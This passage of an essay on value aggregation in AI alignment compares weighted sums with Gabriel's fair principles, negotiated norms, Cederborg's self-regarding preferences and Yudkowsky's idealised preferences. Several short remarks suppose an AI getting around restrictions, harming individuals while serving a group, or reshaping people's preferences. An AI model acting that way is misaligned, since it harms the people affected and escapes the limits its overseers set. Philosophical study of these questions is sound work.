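All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. Repeating the same question changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 per cent of cases. If two people let a model choose the rule, the choice therefore depends partly on chance and on which company's model they use.

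Du calls the right to settle this question "aggregation-rule authority". The experiments covered only two people, five options and explicit ratings on a shared scale. One user made each request and could hand the choice of rule to the model without asking the other person, so returning the choice to "the user" doesn't guarantee that everyone affected has a say. With billions of people, asking everyone wouldn't be enough either, because people who disagree about the outcome may also disagree about the rule and how to choose it.

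### Principles people accept on reflection

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that AI should follow fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else, so building an AI around that theory would impose it on them. But people can accept the same principle for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights have worked well in practice.

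Gabriel thinks satisfying preferences isn't enough. People sometimes want things that harm them, and sometimes want to control how others live. Someone who has always been poor may also want too little because they have learned to expect hardly anything, and an AI that reads their preferences correctly will learn those low expectations too.

Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles. We could look for principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights. We could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society (the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance"). Or people could decide through discussion and voting.

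Defenders of the weighted sum can accept much of this. Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance too, and argued that people behind it would choose the equally weighted sum. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. So the two sides can agree on the procedure and still disagree about how cautious people would be when following it.

Gabriel also cites Arrow's theorem as an argument against aggregation, though a weighted sum avoids the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences. Voting on principles is also a way of aggregating views, and Gabriel admits that it may raise the same paradoxes. He replies that no system will be perfect, but people can compare the proposals in public debate and build support for the better ones. This seems right, but a defender of weighted sums could give the same reply.

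Principles may work better as limits on a weighted sum than as a replacement for it. Gabriel notes that people agree most widely on rights not to be harmed, and that these rights leave many decisions open. For example, an AI dividing 100 units under a rule against harming anyone still has to decide how much each person gets.

### Negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace the idea of one AI that serves everyone's combined preferences with many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have negotiated for its job. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming other people. Copyright holders might get a veto over a model that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy having such a model.

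They think people are more likely to agree on such norms than on a single scale for comparing every consequence. They also doubt that any company able to build an impartial AI for all of humanity would have an incentive to do it. An attempt would more likely produce an AI that served its creators' values.

People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow the norms people would agree on if they negotiated. Where an AI barely affects anyone besides its users, each party could also use its own system, and if they failed to agree they would lose only the benefits of sharing one. The remaining cases are more dangerous, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree at least on minimum safety standards.

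A defender of aggregation might reply that negotiation favours whoever has the least to lose if talks fail. When Alice could seize 20 of Bob's units, he accepted a deal that left him below his baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the parties to start from a fair position, or to justify the norms on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But people who can't agree on fair weights may also disagree about which starting positions are fair or which objections are reasonable. And showing that people would have agreed to a norm doesn't show that they actually consented to it.

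Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule an AI uses to make decisions from the standard we use to judge the results. Their opponents can use this distinction too: they could judge outcomes by a weighted sum and still want AIs to follow negotiated norms, because norms are easier to check and may prevent conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one might defend norms by their consequences, but negotiation appeals to them because nobody has to agree on which consequences are best.

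Their doubts about developers' incentives are a good reason not to expect an impartial AI, but they aren't relevant to whether people would endorse its decisions if somebody built one.

### A say over preferences about oneself

Thomas Cederborg's objection applies even to an AI that weights everyone equally and makes no mistakes. He imagines a man, Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop liking it, and each of them feels as strongly as he does. The AI can change him without side effects, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy.

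If a group wants to change Dave and he wants to be left alone, an AI that does what the group wants will change him. With equal weights, two people who want the change as strongly as he opposes it are enough to outvote him. An AI that gave Dave real influence over which preferences about him it adopts would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both follow the will of a group and give each member this kind of influence.

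Cederborg considers this influence necessary for safety, but not sufficient. A very capable AI could get around most restrictions on how it may treat someone, so that person's treatment depends on whether the AI is trying to help or hurt them. One person's weight among billions hardly affects which of these the AI tries to do. He therefore thinks that an ordinary person has no reason to expect help rather than harm.

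He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. If the man wants to upload his mind to a computer, an AI that serves him might destroy every cell in his body without having misunderstood him. Similarly, an AI that correctly serves a group might be terrible for the people in it.

The comparison is imperfect because the AI's objective includes a utility function for every positively weighted person but none for the man's cells. People also tend to care far more about their own lives than strangers do. Strangers' weak preferences about Dave's knuckles can still add up, as weak concern for future strangers did, but the AI will leave him alone as long as their total is smaller than his own preference. So Dave often has some reason to expect help, but no guarantee.

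Giving everyone control over their own lives can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose Alice hums, and she and Dave each gain 1 point from their own habit and lose 3 from the other's. If each has the final say over their own habit, both keep their habits and end up at −2. Both would prefer the AI to remove both habits, which would leave each of them at 0. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that personal rights can conflict with unanimous preferences in this way.

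Cederborg's proposal allows a deal here, since the AI may count a preference about Dave if he approves. Alice and Dave could each consent in return for the other's consent. Deals among billions of people would be much harder to reach. The AI would also have to decide whom each preference is about, and this was already unclear in the dispute over the temple stones.

Even so, as Cederborg points out, a weighted sum can't give people special influence over decisions about themselves. Dave may accept that others should have a say in how the AI divides resources, but not in what sort of person he is. Raising his weight would give him more influence over that, but also over everything else.

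### When only the idealised person approves

Some of these conflicts might disappear if the AI used idealised preferences. People who knew more and had thought longer might no longer mind Dave's knuckles. But the idealised person may approve of an outcome that the actual person rejects.

Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to do what they would want if they knew more. They look at its plan before letting it act and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would endorse the plan if they knew more, but as they are, they would rather not have the AI.

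The Greeks can't easily tell whether their horror comes from a moral mistake that they would eventually correct or from a fault in the AI. A fault could destroy their world if they refuse to look at the plan, but looking may tempt them to replace it with one they like better. Arbital suggests letting one person see the plan and answer only "proceed" or "stop". This would prevent the builders from editing it, but a judge who also loves glorious deaths in battle would probably stop a plan that was working properly.

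Idealisation may also change less than its supporters hope. Gabriel points out that someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to hurt people. An AI could use a stricter kind of idealisation that removes such goals, but its designers would have to decide which goals are bad. Cederborg warns against adjusting idealisation until it makes fanatics harmless. He would rather idealise the fanatic honestly and give the heretic a say over any preferences about himself.

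Gabriel's own test is whether actual people keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice. The test could reveal problems nobody predicted, but it's reliable only if the AI hasn't changed people's preferences in the meantime. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices. If people today are making similar mistakes, principles that correct those mistakes might fail his test at first.

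### Agreeing on the method first

Yudkowsky answers that people can agree on a method before they know what it will produce. He describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other's figure be programmed into an AI or accept a figure halfway between the two. But both might agree to an AI that works out the mass from the evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks people could agree in the same way on an AI that follows everyone's idealised preferences. Before anyone knows the results, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's idealised preferences instead of Bob's, unless Carol has some reason to think Alice's are closer to her own. Including everyone equally then looks like an obvious choice. He adds that agreement is easier if the AI hasn't yet produced an answer, or doesn't reveal it.

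The physicists can agree because the electron has only one mass, and good evidence should convince whoever was wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people's idealised preferences may still differ. Even if they don't, people might agree to the method only because each expects to win. Suppose Alice wants a park and Bob wants housing on the same land. Each values their own choice at 10, the other's at 0 and the baseline at 6. Alice is 80 per cent sure that both of them would want the park after reflection, and Bob is equally sure that both would want housing. Each therefore expects 8 from the method, which is more than the baseline, so both endorse it. If the AI then finds that both would want the park, Bob gets 0 by his actual preferences.

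This agreement resembles the one about the bridge, which the groups supported because they expected different results from it. Bob might still accept the park if he cares more about following his own better judgment than about getting housing. Otherwise, hearing that a wiser Bob would have liked the park may not console him.

One commenter on Arbital's account also doubted that equal weights for all living people are an obvious choice. Others might want to weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived, future generations or all creatures whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Yudkowsky defends the choice on the grounds that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can object to the project and withdraw their support. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. He would include powerless people too, partly because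 they will live in the future the AI creates.

The commenter argued that, if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to resist. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter accepted that growth could make up for this if people only wanted happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and satisfying one person's preferences about it takes resources that someone else would use differently.
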